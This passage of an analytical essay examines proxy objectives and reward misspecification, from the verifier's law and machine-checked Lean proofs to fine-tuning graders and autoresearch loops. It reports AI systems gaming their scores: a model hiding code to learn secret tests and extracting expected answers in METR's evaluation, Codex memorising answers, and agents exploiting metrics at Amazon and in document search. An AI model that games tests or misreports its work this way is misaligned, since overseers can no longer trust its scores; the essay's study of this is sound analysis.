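The theorem assumes that the machine can always gain on the proxy by taking resources from something the proxy ignores. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine instead leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, and the proxy values the counted attributes as the person does, every gain on the proxy is a real gain. In the square-root example, this would mean giving each good its own budget. Some uses come close to this, such as a program that finds a shorter mathematical proof, which takes little from anything else that people value.

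It is harder to apply as a rule for building machines, because someone has to specify what the machine should leave alone, and the list of things people care about is long and partly unknown. Anyone who could write out the whole list could have put more of it in the objective.

A bad outcome can occur even without several goods competing for a budget. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with one real goal and one stepping stone towards it. Reaching the goal gives a large reward, M, but the agent then has to spend a very long time elsewhere before it can try again. Suppose M is 100 and the round trip takes 1,000 steps, so that pursuing the goal yields about 0.1 a step. If the proxy also gives a twentieth of M for each step at the stepping stone, the agent gets 5 a step by staying there forever, and never reaches the goal. Designers can easily make this mistake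 because they often reward intermediate progress to speed up learning. The goal and the stepping stone arguably compete for time, but the proxy fails because it gives a little credit to the wrong thing, not because it leaves something out.

### Correcting the proxy on the way

The theorem also assumes that the person sets the proxy once and never changes it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax this by letting the person look at the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the machine off.

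In the worst case this doesn't help at all. A machine could destroy a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny gain on the proxy before the first inspection, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The paper therefore also assumes that the machine is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted good only to free up resources for a counted one. The person should then put in the proxy whatever currently gives the most extra benefit per unit of resources. Close enough to the starting point, every rise in that proxy is a real improvement, and the person can make a series of such improvements by updating the proxy as priorities change.

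This works only if the machine doesn't change the world too much between inspections. In the square-root example, suppose a starts at 1 and b at 9. A person who checks after every unit of change will stop the machine at the even split, where the benefit is 4.47. If the machine has the same objective but moves eight units before the first check, the benefit will be back at 4.00, and if it moves nine, the benefit will be 3.16. The person could still reverse the damage by switching the proxy to b, unless the damage is permanent. Wiener had named the same two dangers, speed and irrevocability, sixty years earlier.

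The person also has to see what is happening to the omitted goods and judge how much each one matters at that moment. This is much of the work of validation, so correction is a good substitute for checking in advance mainly where people can easily observe the omitted goods, as Dantzig could by tasting the bouillon. Correction is harder in the cases in Christiano's argument, where people used the proxy because they couldn't measure what they wanted.

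AI might help with those cases. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that a half-broken world of bad proxies would not last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and to undo most of the harm from things like Facebook's maximisation of clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano wrote in the same exchange that his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and that he was describing the most likely way to fail.

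Christiano and Shulman disagree partly about whether people would recognise that failure. Christiano thought developers could probably train systems to act only in ways that look acceptable to people on video, which would rule out obvious disasters such as killing. But he expected that the videos would still look fine once things had gone badly wrong, and that the facts needed to see the problem would be too complicated for any human reviewer to understand.

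## The case against worry: methods go where success can be checked

Christiano worried about goals that people can't measure. The opposing view draws a more comforting conclusion from the same limit on trial and error. If training a powerful system takes good measurement, powerful systems should appear mainly where good measurement exists. The premise that many adopters skip validation would then be false for the most powerful uses.

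### The verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task's answers are to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. He expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

Many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

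Wei names five conditions that make a task easy to train on. The table applies them to a formal proof, which a computer can check line by line, and to the fullness score that Dantzig gave his diet program.

| Wei's condition | Formal proof of a stated theorem | Dantzig's fullness score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Only roughly |
| Checking one solution takes seconds | Usually, though very long proofs take longer | Yes |
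| A computer can check many solutions at once | Yes | Yes |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes, if the theorem is stated correctly | Only on ordinary menus |
| Scores rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them | No | Yes |

These conditions matter because a neural network learns most when it can take many steps with a clear signal at each one. If a grader takes one second per attempt, 1,000 copies of it can mark 86 million attempts a day, whereas a diet trial can take two years to give its first result.

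People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Once someone has written an answer key for a mathematics contest, or thorough tests for a program, checking each new attempt takes almost no effort.

Wei's main example is Google's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly proposes solutions and keeps the ones that score well. One task it was given was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. The usual worry in machine learning, that a system will fit its training problems too closely and fail on new ones, doesn't apply here because the goal is to solve only this problem and the score measures exactly what the mathematicians want.

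Wei was writing about training, not safety, but his law suggests that the strongest optimisers will arrive first where objectives are sound. He supports it by noting that AI has solved most benchmarks so far, but he also notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few of the tasks that could have counted against his law, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

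### Machine-checked mathematics

The best support for this view comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step is valid. No referee could read that much, but a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

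Experts in Lean and number theory vetted the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the Lean code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the vetted statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. One of them took just under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

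Even a proof checker can have flaws that a strong optimiser could find. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, and some people feared that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has never seen an agent try this without being asked to. He still built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the communities used it on the Riemann hypothesis. This is a rare case of people improving how an objective is validated because optimisers had improved, before anyone had reported harm.

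The remaining check, which no kernel can do, is whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. The mathematics blog Xena gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is that no natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false.

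That mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. It is more dangerous to accidentally add a condition that no numbers meet. The statement would then be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it. A search for any valid proof would find that one first, much as Dantzig's program found the vinegar.

For the Riemann hypothesis, people had ruled this out in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how the formal statement entered Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, more than a year before the proof. People had therefore fixed and vetted the objective independently of the system that later met it.

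Other statements are harder to check. The AI company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding just the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since the theorem would be false if the list were missing a group. But this evidence comes from the optimiser, and it wouldn't expose a definition that was too loose.

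A reader can also misunderstand what a computer has checked. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

Better optimisers have also greatly reduced the work of checking. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that people needed about 20 work-years to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres. Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 26 times as long, in 11 days. This counts against the premise that the work of validation always falls more slowly than the work of search. However, this saves work only in checking the proofs, and an expert still has to read the statements being proved.

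Correctness is also only part of what mathematicians want from a proof. They want its ideas explained too, and a checker can't score an explanation. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to explanations of the new ideas in Alpöge's work.

### A fast score can still be wrong

Dantzig's fullness score meets three of Wei's conditions because it is fast, works on many menus at once and ranks them. Those conditions make an objective easy to train on, but they don't show that it is right. Wei also requires the check to track quality closely, and this is the condition that tests whether the objective is right.

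The same software tests can become a much less reliable check when the task is harder. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 1 per cent of faulty ones. If half of 1,000 attempts are correct, about 505 pass, and 99 per cent of those are correct. If only one attempt in 1,000 is correct, about 11 pass, and only one of those is correct. Training on whatever passes would then mostly reward faulty programs.

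Strong models also look for such gaps. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of automatically scored software tasks. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. It is some comfort that the evaluators caught this cheating, but they did so by looking beyond the score.

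Selection may also affect which uses a method reaches first more than it affects the final mix. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 possible uses have validated objectives. At first, people adopt the method in 90 of those 100 and in 1 per cent of the other 900, so 9 of the 99 uses, or 9 per cent, lack validated objectives. After the method improves, people adopt it in all of the 100 and in 20 per cent of the rest, so 180 of the 280 uses, or 64 per cent, lack them. Wei could therefore be right about which tasks come first while the worried side is right about where most uses end up.

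### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Another reason for calm is that the most dangerous fields are slow to adopt new technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" technologies. The paper offers this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its near future and a prescription for how to treat it. Only the prediction bears on whether objectives will go unchecked.

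Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method from the building of products and the spread of those products among users, each of which has its own pace. Narayanan illustrates the stages in slides for the World Bank: a language model is an invention, an AI code editor is a product, and people making simple apps with it are early adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in safety-critical fields, use lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators change slowly. If a hospital waits for trials before it lets a program choose treatments, the trials test the program's effect on patients' health, whatever objective its developers trained it on.

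They also argue that benchmark scores are a poor guide to usefulness, and recent figures support them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths that benchmark trends suggest models can handle with those OpenAI and Google found in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Buyers who try a model on their own work will notice a gap that large, and may well put off adopting it.

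The weak point in this argument is that most uses of AI don't need a regulator's approval. AI has already spread quickly among US firms, including health care businesses. Rules for medical devices don't stop a doctor from asking a general chatbot a question. *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) reports that spending on AI in law roughly tripled in 2026. Yet that November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 completed only about 16 per cent of the tasks on one benchmark of realistic legal work. Lawyers are buying AI before it has mastered their job, though they may be using it for easier work than the benchmark covers, and they can read what it drafts.

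Delay also only helps if someone uses the time to gather evidence. In New York, RAND's evidence on fire severity came five years after the first closures.

The prediction has to be tested against how people adopt AI, so a jump in AI capabilities wouldn't refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their 2025 follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled that interest in their essay surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5, because their argument didn't depend on how good any one model was.

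### Many services, each with its own test

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a third reason in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services instead of a single agent with its own goals. One service might translate documents and another design machine parts, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. Some services would develop and test new ones, so the collection could learn to do almost anything.

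This would make validation much easier, since a translation service needs to be tested only on translation. It would also limit the damage from a bad objective, because a service with a fixed budget can't take many resources from the valuable things its proxy leaves out.

Drexler's description of AI systems no longer fits well. A single trained model now writes programs, drafts contracts and proves theorems, partly because it is so easy to reuse. His description of the work is more accurate, since companies often give a general model one job at a time, with a set of permitted tools and a test at the end.

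But giving a system a bounded job doesn't limit what the system can do. GPT-5.6 Sol was working on separate software tasks, each with its own test, and it used its general skill at breaking into software to get at the answers. A program that could only translate could not have done this.

People can also test every part of a system without testing whether the whole serves its purpose. New York's modellers, for example, tested their formulas but not the link between response time and lives saved. A company that runs fifty well-tested AI services still has to ask what they achieve together.

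### Progress on tasks that are hard to score

METR found that AI models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, where they should be stalling if methods went only where success is easy to check. Its review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is the best test of this so far. The review measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. On largely software tasks, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

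AI models are still behind on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage. The same summary reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two verdicts are hard to reconcile, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

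Todd argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to verify. He points out that verifiability is a matter of degree and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. One of his examples is a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, which models and human experts each score. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. He also cites readers' preferences for AI-written prose and the share of book revenue, about 10 per cent, that goes to partly AI-generated books.

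These are good reasons to expect people to use AI for such work, but each of these measures is a proxy. The philosophy benchmark rewards agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and book sales measure what people buy.

The verifier's law is about training, so it has another problem when skills carry over to new tasks. A model can learn from well-checked programs and proofs and then advise a manager on strategy, where nobody has a good test. Even if its training objective was validated for programs and proofs, that isn't evidence about the advice.

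Models may also be worse at choosing an objective than at pursuing one. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model it had previously evaluated could solve. On a more open-ended research task, the same model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. That is only one task, and later models may do better. METR (2026) reported that the successor model Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up from Fable 5.1, but made that claim only for verifiable tasks.

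### What would change each side's mind

The worry that unchecked objectives will spread would be weaker if validation kept pace as methods reached new fields. One sign would be firms routinely testing AI against outcomes before relying on it, even where no regulator requires this. Another would be more cases like Lean, in which better AI makes checking easier and people strengthen the check before they need to. Wei's side would also be stronger if progress stalled on hard-to-score tasks but was rapid in mathematics and coding.

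Someone who trusts selection should worry more if strong models take over decisions in fields that have no agreed measure of success, before there is evidence of how well they work. The strongest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be a safety-critical field handing important decisions to AI within a few years and without trials. Drexler's view would be weakened most if companies largely stopped giving AI bounded jobs and instead used long-running agents with broad goals, testing them only on whether the business did well.

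Both sides could learn a lot from a survey of recent adopters. The Census Bureau already asks firms whether they use AI. It could also ask what they use to judge the results, and whether they tested that measure before relying on it.

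## Can an optimiser be aimed at a new objective that nobody has checked?

Until somebody runs such a survey, the best evidence comes from the tools people use to run searches and from accounts of their use. A tool could be designed to run only after someone had validated the objective. None of the tools described here works that way, so any checking is up to the people involved.

### A service that needs only a number

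Google built a service called Vizier to choose settings for machine-learning systems and other things that are slow to test. Suppose a baker wants to use it to make a better cookie. The baker lists the settings, such as oven temperature and amount of sugar, gives the permitted range for each, then names a score and states whether to raise or lower it. Vizier suggests a combination, the baker tries it and reports the score, and Vizier uses that result to make the next suggestion. Engineers call this black-box optimisation because the service gets only the settings and the resulting scores.

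Between suggestions, Vizier's standard algorithm fits a statistical model to the scores so far. The model gives every untried combination a predicted score, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. Roughly, the algorithm suggests the combination with the highest μ + cσ, where c is a constant. If c is 2, a recipe with a predicted score of 6.0 and an uncertainty of 0.1 gets 6.2, while one with 5.5 and 0.6 gets 6.7, so Vizier suggests the less certain recipe.

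Google's engineers tried Vizier on chocolate-chip cookies, using ratings from colleagues who ate them as the score. That objective needed little validation because the tasters were rating what the engineers wanted to improve.

According to *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (2024), Google's Vizier service has tuned more than 70 million objectives across the company, which also sells it to outside customers. *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020) explains that users only have to choose a search algorithm and submit a configuration file, while Vizier manages the computers and the schedule. An independent reviewer who spent one hour on each objective would need about 35,000 work-years.

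That figure exaggerates the problem, though, because machine-learning teams repeatedly tune for the same few measures, such as accuracy on data kept out of training, and one good validation can cover many of those uses. The number of objectives therefore doesn't show what share lacked validation. Only the users know what their scores stand for, and the published descriptions of Vizier don't record whether they checked.

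### Customers who write their own graders

Reinforcement fine-tuning gives customers much more powerful search. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program or model whose score for each response serves as the reward. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the example of a model that answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. The score is

0.5 × verdict + 0.5 × explanation

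The verdict part is 1 if the model correctly answers "yes", "no" or "needs review", and 0 otherwise. A second model rates the explanation from 0 to 1. A wrong verdict with an explanation rated 1 scores 0.5, the same as a correct verdict with an explanation rated 0. A customer might consider the wrong verdict far worse, but training will reward both equally unless the customer changes the weights.

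According to OpenAI's *Graders*, customers can also grade by exact match, by overlap with a reference text, or with almost any Python function that finishes within two minutes. They can test a grader before training, but the errors listed in OpenAI's *Alpha* concern such things as formulas that the system can't read. The template for a Python grader satisfies the stated format, but no model could learn from it because it gives every answer full marks.

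After training, OpenAI tests the model for 13 kinds of harmful output, including harassment and instructions for self-harm, and blocks deployment if too many examples in any category fail. These tests don't check whether the grader rewards good answers about security. OpenAI leaves that to customers. It warns them that a model may learn to exploit the grader, and advises them to compare the grader's scores with those of human experts. For a narrow task like this one, an expert could probably rate enough answers for this comparison in a few days.

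OpenAI's dashboard also shows a score on a "validation set" of prompts that the customer has kept out of training. The term could mislead a newcomer, because the same grader grades the answers. A rising score shows that the model can do well by the grader's standard on new prompts, but it is no evidence that the grader is right. OpenAI also keeps the three versions of the model with the highest validation scores, so a faulty grader affects both training and the choice of versions to keep.

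According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed this service to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting training jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a similar service in which customers also define the graders.

Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, leaves even more to the customer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* says that customers write the training environment, the loss function and the evaluations, while the company runs "the exact computation you specified" on its own machines. The company's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) disclaims responsibility for the models that customers fine-tune. Under these terms, the company may monitor how customers use the service but is not obliged to.

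A tutorial, Thinking Machines Lab's *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows how little the training procedure depends on the grader. The model makes eight attempts at a school mathematics problem, and each attempt gets a reward r of 1 if its final number is correct and 0 if not. Training then uses each attempt's advantage:

advantage = r − (average r of the eight attempts)

If two of eight attempts are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, subtracting the average score gives the correct attempts 0.75 each and the other six −0.25, which makes answers like the correct ones more likely. A customer could replace the grader with one that counts exclamation marks, and the subtraction would work just as well.

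In one customer's project, described in *Teaching an LLM to Explore*, Alshehri (2026) trained a model to search through documents and rewarded it for intermediate steps. The model found a shortcut that earned these rewards without achieving the real aim, and half of its outputs described an action instead of answering the question. Of three training runs, the one with the lowest reward produced the best model, so choosing by reward would have meant picking a worse one. Alshehri looked at the outputs and fixed the fault.

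### The flipped sign

If someone reversed the sign of every reward, the same training procedure would make the worst answers more likely. OpenAI's researchers did this by accident while training a language model to continue text in ways people liked, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the bug.

Human labellers chose the best of several continuations, and a second network learned to predict their judgements. The training objective was

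R = r − β × KL

where r is the predicted human rating, KL measures how far the model has moved from its original way of writing, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The penalty is there to keep the text natural.

The bug, introduced when someone reorganised the code, reversed the sign of R and also the sign of the KL penalty within it. Reversing R alone would have given −r + β × KL, which rewards bad ratings and unnatural writing, and would probably have produced gibberish. With both signs reversed, the model was maximising −r − β × KL, which rewards natural text that people would rate as low as possible. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage.

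The optimiser worked correctly on the wrong objective. Anyone could have seen the mistake by reading a few outputs, but the researchers were asleep and discovered it only after training had finished. They later suggested letting any labeller halt training, much as Toyota workers can pull a cord to stop the production line.

The same project had a less obvious fault that persisted despite much closer attention. The researchers also trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The labellers preferred one model's summaries to human-written ones for 84 per cent of the news articles and 96 per cent of the posts. But the model was mostly copying, lifting whole sentences 98 per cent of the time for news and 71 per cent for Reddit.

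The researchers suspected that labellers looked mainly for copied text because this let them work quickly. Copying did have an advantage in accuracy. Of the 30 summaries of each kind that the researchers checked, the copying model got 29 right for news and 26 for Reddit, while models that copied less got at most 20. Still, the labels rewarded something other than the quality the researchers had intended. They found this out only by analysing where the sentences came from, because the summaries looked fine to the people rating them.

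### Agents that rewrite code to raise a score

Google's AlphaEvolve, the system in Wei's hexagon example, searches over programs. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores programs, and language models propose changes. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* that this approach assumes a human expert has already worked out what to measure.

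Google tested that assumption for at least one important use. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in the company's data centres by scoring candidates in a simulator that used records of past workloads. After Google put the rule into service, measurements from the real machines confirmed the simulator's results. The rule recovers about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources on average. This validation was relatively easy because Google owned the data centres and was already measuring how well it used them.

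In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a much simpler system called autoresearch. A coding agent edits a 630-line program that trains a small language model, runs a short experiment, and keeps the edit if the score improves. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Combined, these improvements also made a larger model train 11 per cent faster, which is some evidence that they were not specific to the small model.

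Karpathy wrote that agents could do the same for "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". His condition concerns only how much computation the metric takes, not whether it is right. Critics objected that companies had for years used automated search to design AI models. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker than his agent, which could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. Users have to supply the score in both cases, so the main change is that many more people can now aim a strong search at a score of their own.

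People quickly reused the loop. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes an agent that used it to develop prediction models scored on two metrics. Its instructions were not to pause and ask a human whether to continue. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a version to speed up Liquid, the company's software for building web pages. After around 120 experiments, Liquid ran 53 per cent faster on the benchmark, according to Willison (2026). Lütke could rely on 974 tests that other people had already written to check that Liquid still worked properly. Speed alone would have been a bad objective, because a program can run faster by skipping work it is supposed to do.

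### One loop, step by step

Askarbekuly and colleagues ran the loop on a problem from their own product, an app that helps people memorise the Quran. Given an imperfect transcript of someone reciting, a program has to identify the verses and split the transcript between them. The loop went as follows:

1. The agent reads fixed instructions and starts with a program that declines to answer, which scores 2.0. Lower scores are better.
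2. It tries one idea by editing its own solution files, and saves the change.
3. A scoring script that the agent can't edit runs the program on 258 recordings. It adds up the errors in identifying verses, splitting the text and rejecting recordings that aren't recitation.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
5. It repeats this until it has used up 30 experiments or an hour, or has gone about 15 experiments without improving.

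Three runs with Anthropic's Claude Code reached an average score of 0.078, while three with OpenAI's Codex averaged 0.007. Codex achieved its lower score largely by memorising answers. Its programs each contained between 19 and 41 specific verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. Two of the Codex programs scored better than the official answers because the official answers to two recordings were inconsistent with the scoring rules.

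The researchers then repeated the experiment with stricter rules. They set aside recordings for a final test and told the agents about the test, stopped showing them the expected answers, and isolated the runs from one another. The memorising stopped, but because the researchers made all these changes together, we can't tell which mattered most. Codex's programs identified and split verses somewhat better than Claude's on the new recordings. The app now uses the best program, which had about a tenth of the error of the hand-built one.

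This was a cheap fix, since the recordings already had correct answers and the researchers only had to hide some of them. Often no such answers exist. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, used the loop at Amazon to sort millions of books into nested groups. The main score was

0.5 × L₁ + 0.3 × L₂ + 0.2 × L₃

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ measure how similar the books within a group are at each of three levels. The agent discovered that it could raise the score by making the groups smaller, until many of the deeper ones held a single book. This is useless for browsing. The team limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether people could use the groups. In 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, the agent never met the targets for similarity, genre and group size at the same time.

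Chandran and colleagues attribute the problem to the agent treating its metric as the truth rather than a design choice. People noticed the tiny groups and revised the objective, but they could not agree on a better one with the agent because it never raised the question. They also had to discover for themselves that their targets might be incompatible.

### Chip placement

Before anyone can manufacture a chip, engineers have to decide where its larger components go. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), from a team at Google, describes a learning system that places one component at a time on a grid and gets its reward when the layout is complete. The aim is a fast, small chip that uses little power, and the team's "true reward" was the output of a commercial design program.

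That program is too slow to use as a training signal. *On Joint Learning for Solving Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2021) puts the evaluation time at several hours, while a learner needs thousands of examples. At three hours each, 5,000 evaluations in a row would take about 20 months. Google's researchers therefore trained on a proxy:

reward = −(wire length) − λ × (congestion)

Here λ sets how much congestion matters. The estimated wire length for each set of points that a wire must connect was the width plus the height of the smallest box around them. Congestion measured how crowded the busiest tenth of the grid was. The system also couldn't place a component where it would make that part of the chip too dense. The version that Google published in *Nature* in 2021 made density a third penalty in the reward.

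The *Nature* paper reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts. Google evaluated the finished layouts with commercial design software rather than relying on the proxy alone. Google has since used the method, now called AlphaChip, for several generations of its own AI chips.

Other researchers disputed the result. In 2023 Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reported that their reconstruction of the method usually did worse than simulated annealing, a much older search technique. They also found that the proxy correlated poorly with the chip's final measurements. The chip-design researcher Igor Markov argued that Google had not released enough data and code for others to verify its claims. *Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 and removed the warning a year later, when it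 published an addendum from Google's team.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied for Google in 2024 that the San Diego group had not trained the system on other chips first, had used much less computing power and had stopped training too early. They also argued that the group's own data showed a weak positive correlation between the proxy and most of the final measurements, and that the correlation looked low because the group had examined only layouts with good proxy scores.

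Restricting the range in this way tends to lower a correlation, but a strong optimiser ends up among the layouts with good proxy scores, so the proxy's accuracy matters most there. Google's better defence is that it evaluates finished layouts. A weak proxy can still be useful if it leads to several promising layouts and engineers then measure each one properly. The final check takes hours, which is practical for a few layouts but far too slow for training.

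The dispute is mostly about whether the method beats its rivals, which is still unsettled. Both Google and its critics compared the proxy's results with better measurements, so the case is a poor example of an unchecked objective. It does show that checking can be hard for outsiders, because chip designs are usually trade secrets.

### Fixing the objective after seeing the results

Developers have also begun to write down good practice. OpenEnv is an open-source project that gives environments for training AI agents a common interface, so the same commands can run a word game or a calendar task. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), written by the project's maintainers, tells developers to define the task before choosing a reward, including which actions are valid and what counts as finishing. It also tells them to inspect the agent's outputs as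 well as the reward curve.

The maintainers learned some of this from failures. In one environment, a model had to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and the score rewarded bicycle-like shapes even when the drawing had no recognisable bird. Adding a second model to judge the picture didn't help, because its judgements gave the first model too little to learn from. In a project on painting watercolours, an attempt scored zero whenever the scoring program crashed, just as a bad painting would. Sergio Paniego, who ran the project, changed the program to leave those attempts out of training.

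This guidance is good evidence that developers know about the problem, but it doesn't show how many follow the advice. OpenEnv's automatic checks test whether an environment follows its declared interface, so a developer can still package and share one with a bad reward.

Users who see poor results often revise their objectives. Dan Woods used an autoresearch loop to make a very large language model run on a laptop, partly by storing most of its numbers with two bits each. The agent reported no visible loss of quality, though Willison thought its description of the tests was thin. Woods then found that the compressed model could no longer use software tools properly. He switched to four bits, which fixed the problem but cut the speed from more than 5.5 tokens (pieces of text) a second to 4.36.

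Woods, Alshehri and the teams at Amazon and the Quran app all corrected their objectives, which counts against the view that people give an optimiser a number to optimise and never check it again. Correcting an objective after seeing the results may even be sensible for small projects where mistakes are easy to see, such as Dantzig's diet program. But people catch mistakes less often than these examples suggest, because someone who never notices a bad objective can't report it.

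In the Amazon team's second project, the agent improved a system for recommending books. The score was how often a set of six recommendations included the customer's next purchase, and the agent raised it from 3.79 per cent to about 6.9 per cent. Chandran and colleagues say this project could not suffer from fixation on a metric because it had only one. But fixation is still possible with a single metric, and there are then no others that might have revealed it. The system could score well by predicting purchases that customers would have made anyway. Finding out whether its recommendations help people discover books they like would take a trial with customers.

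## Do metrics and loss functions move with the methods?

Customers of a fine-tuning service have to define their own score, but researchers more often borrow one their colleagues already accept. That score sometimes comes from the same field as the method.

### How BLEU scores a translation

The best-documented case is BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published in 2002 because human evaluation of translation programs was slow and expensive. BLEU compares a program's translation with one or more reference translations by people. Let pₙ be the share of the program's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, counting each sequence at most as often as it occurs there. The usual version goes up to sequences of four words:

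BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

The brevity penalty, b, stops a program from scoring well by translating only the few words it is likely to get right. It is 1 if the translation is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the translation.

Suppose the reference is "The committee will meet again on Monday morning". Three possible translations score as follows:

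| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | b | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee will meet on Monday morning | 7/7 | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| The committee will not meet again on Monday morning | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| The panel is due to reconvene on Monday morning | 4/9 | 2/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 1 | 0 |

The second translation gets the highest score, although it has the opposite meaning. The third is correct but gets zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference.

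BLEU's inventors meant it for whole test sets, where such accidents partly cancel out, and they validated it at that level. People rated English translations of Chinese news by three programs and two human translators. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for judges who knew only English and 0.96 for bilingual judges. The test was fairly easy because it compared only five translators of very different quality. But the inventors only wanted developers to be able to "weed out bad ideas from good ideas" quickly.

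### BLEU outside translation

In 2011 Alan Ritter and colleagues treated conversation as a translation problem. They trained a statistical translation program on Twitter exchanges to "translate" a message into a reply. They also took a metric from translation, evaluating the replies with BLEU as well as with human judges. Later researchers continued to use BLEU when they built chatbots from neural networks.

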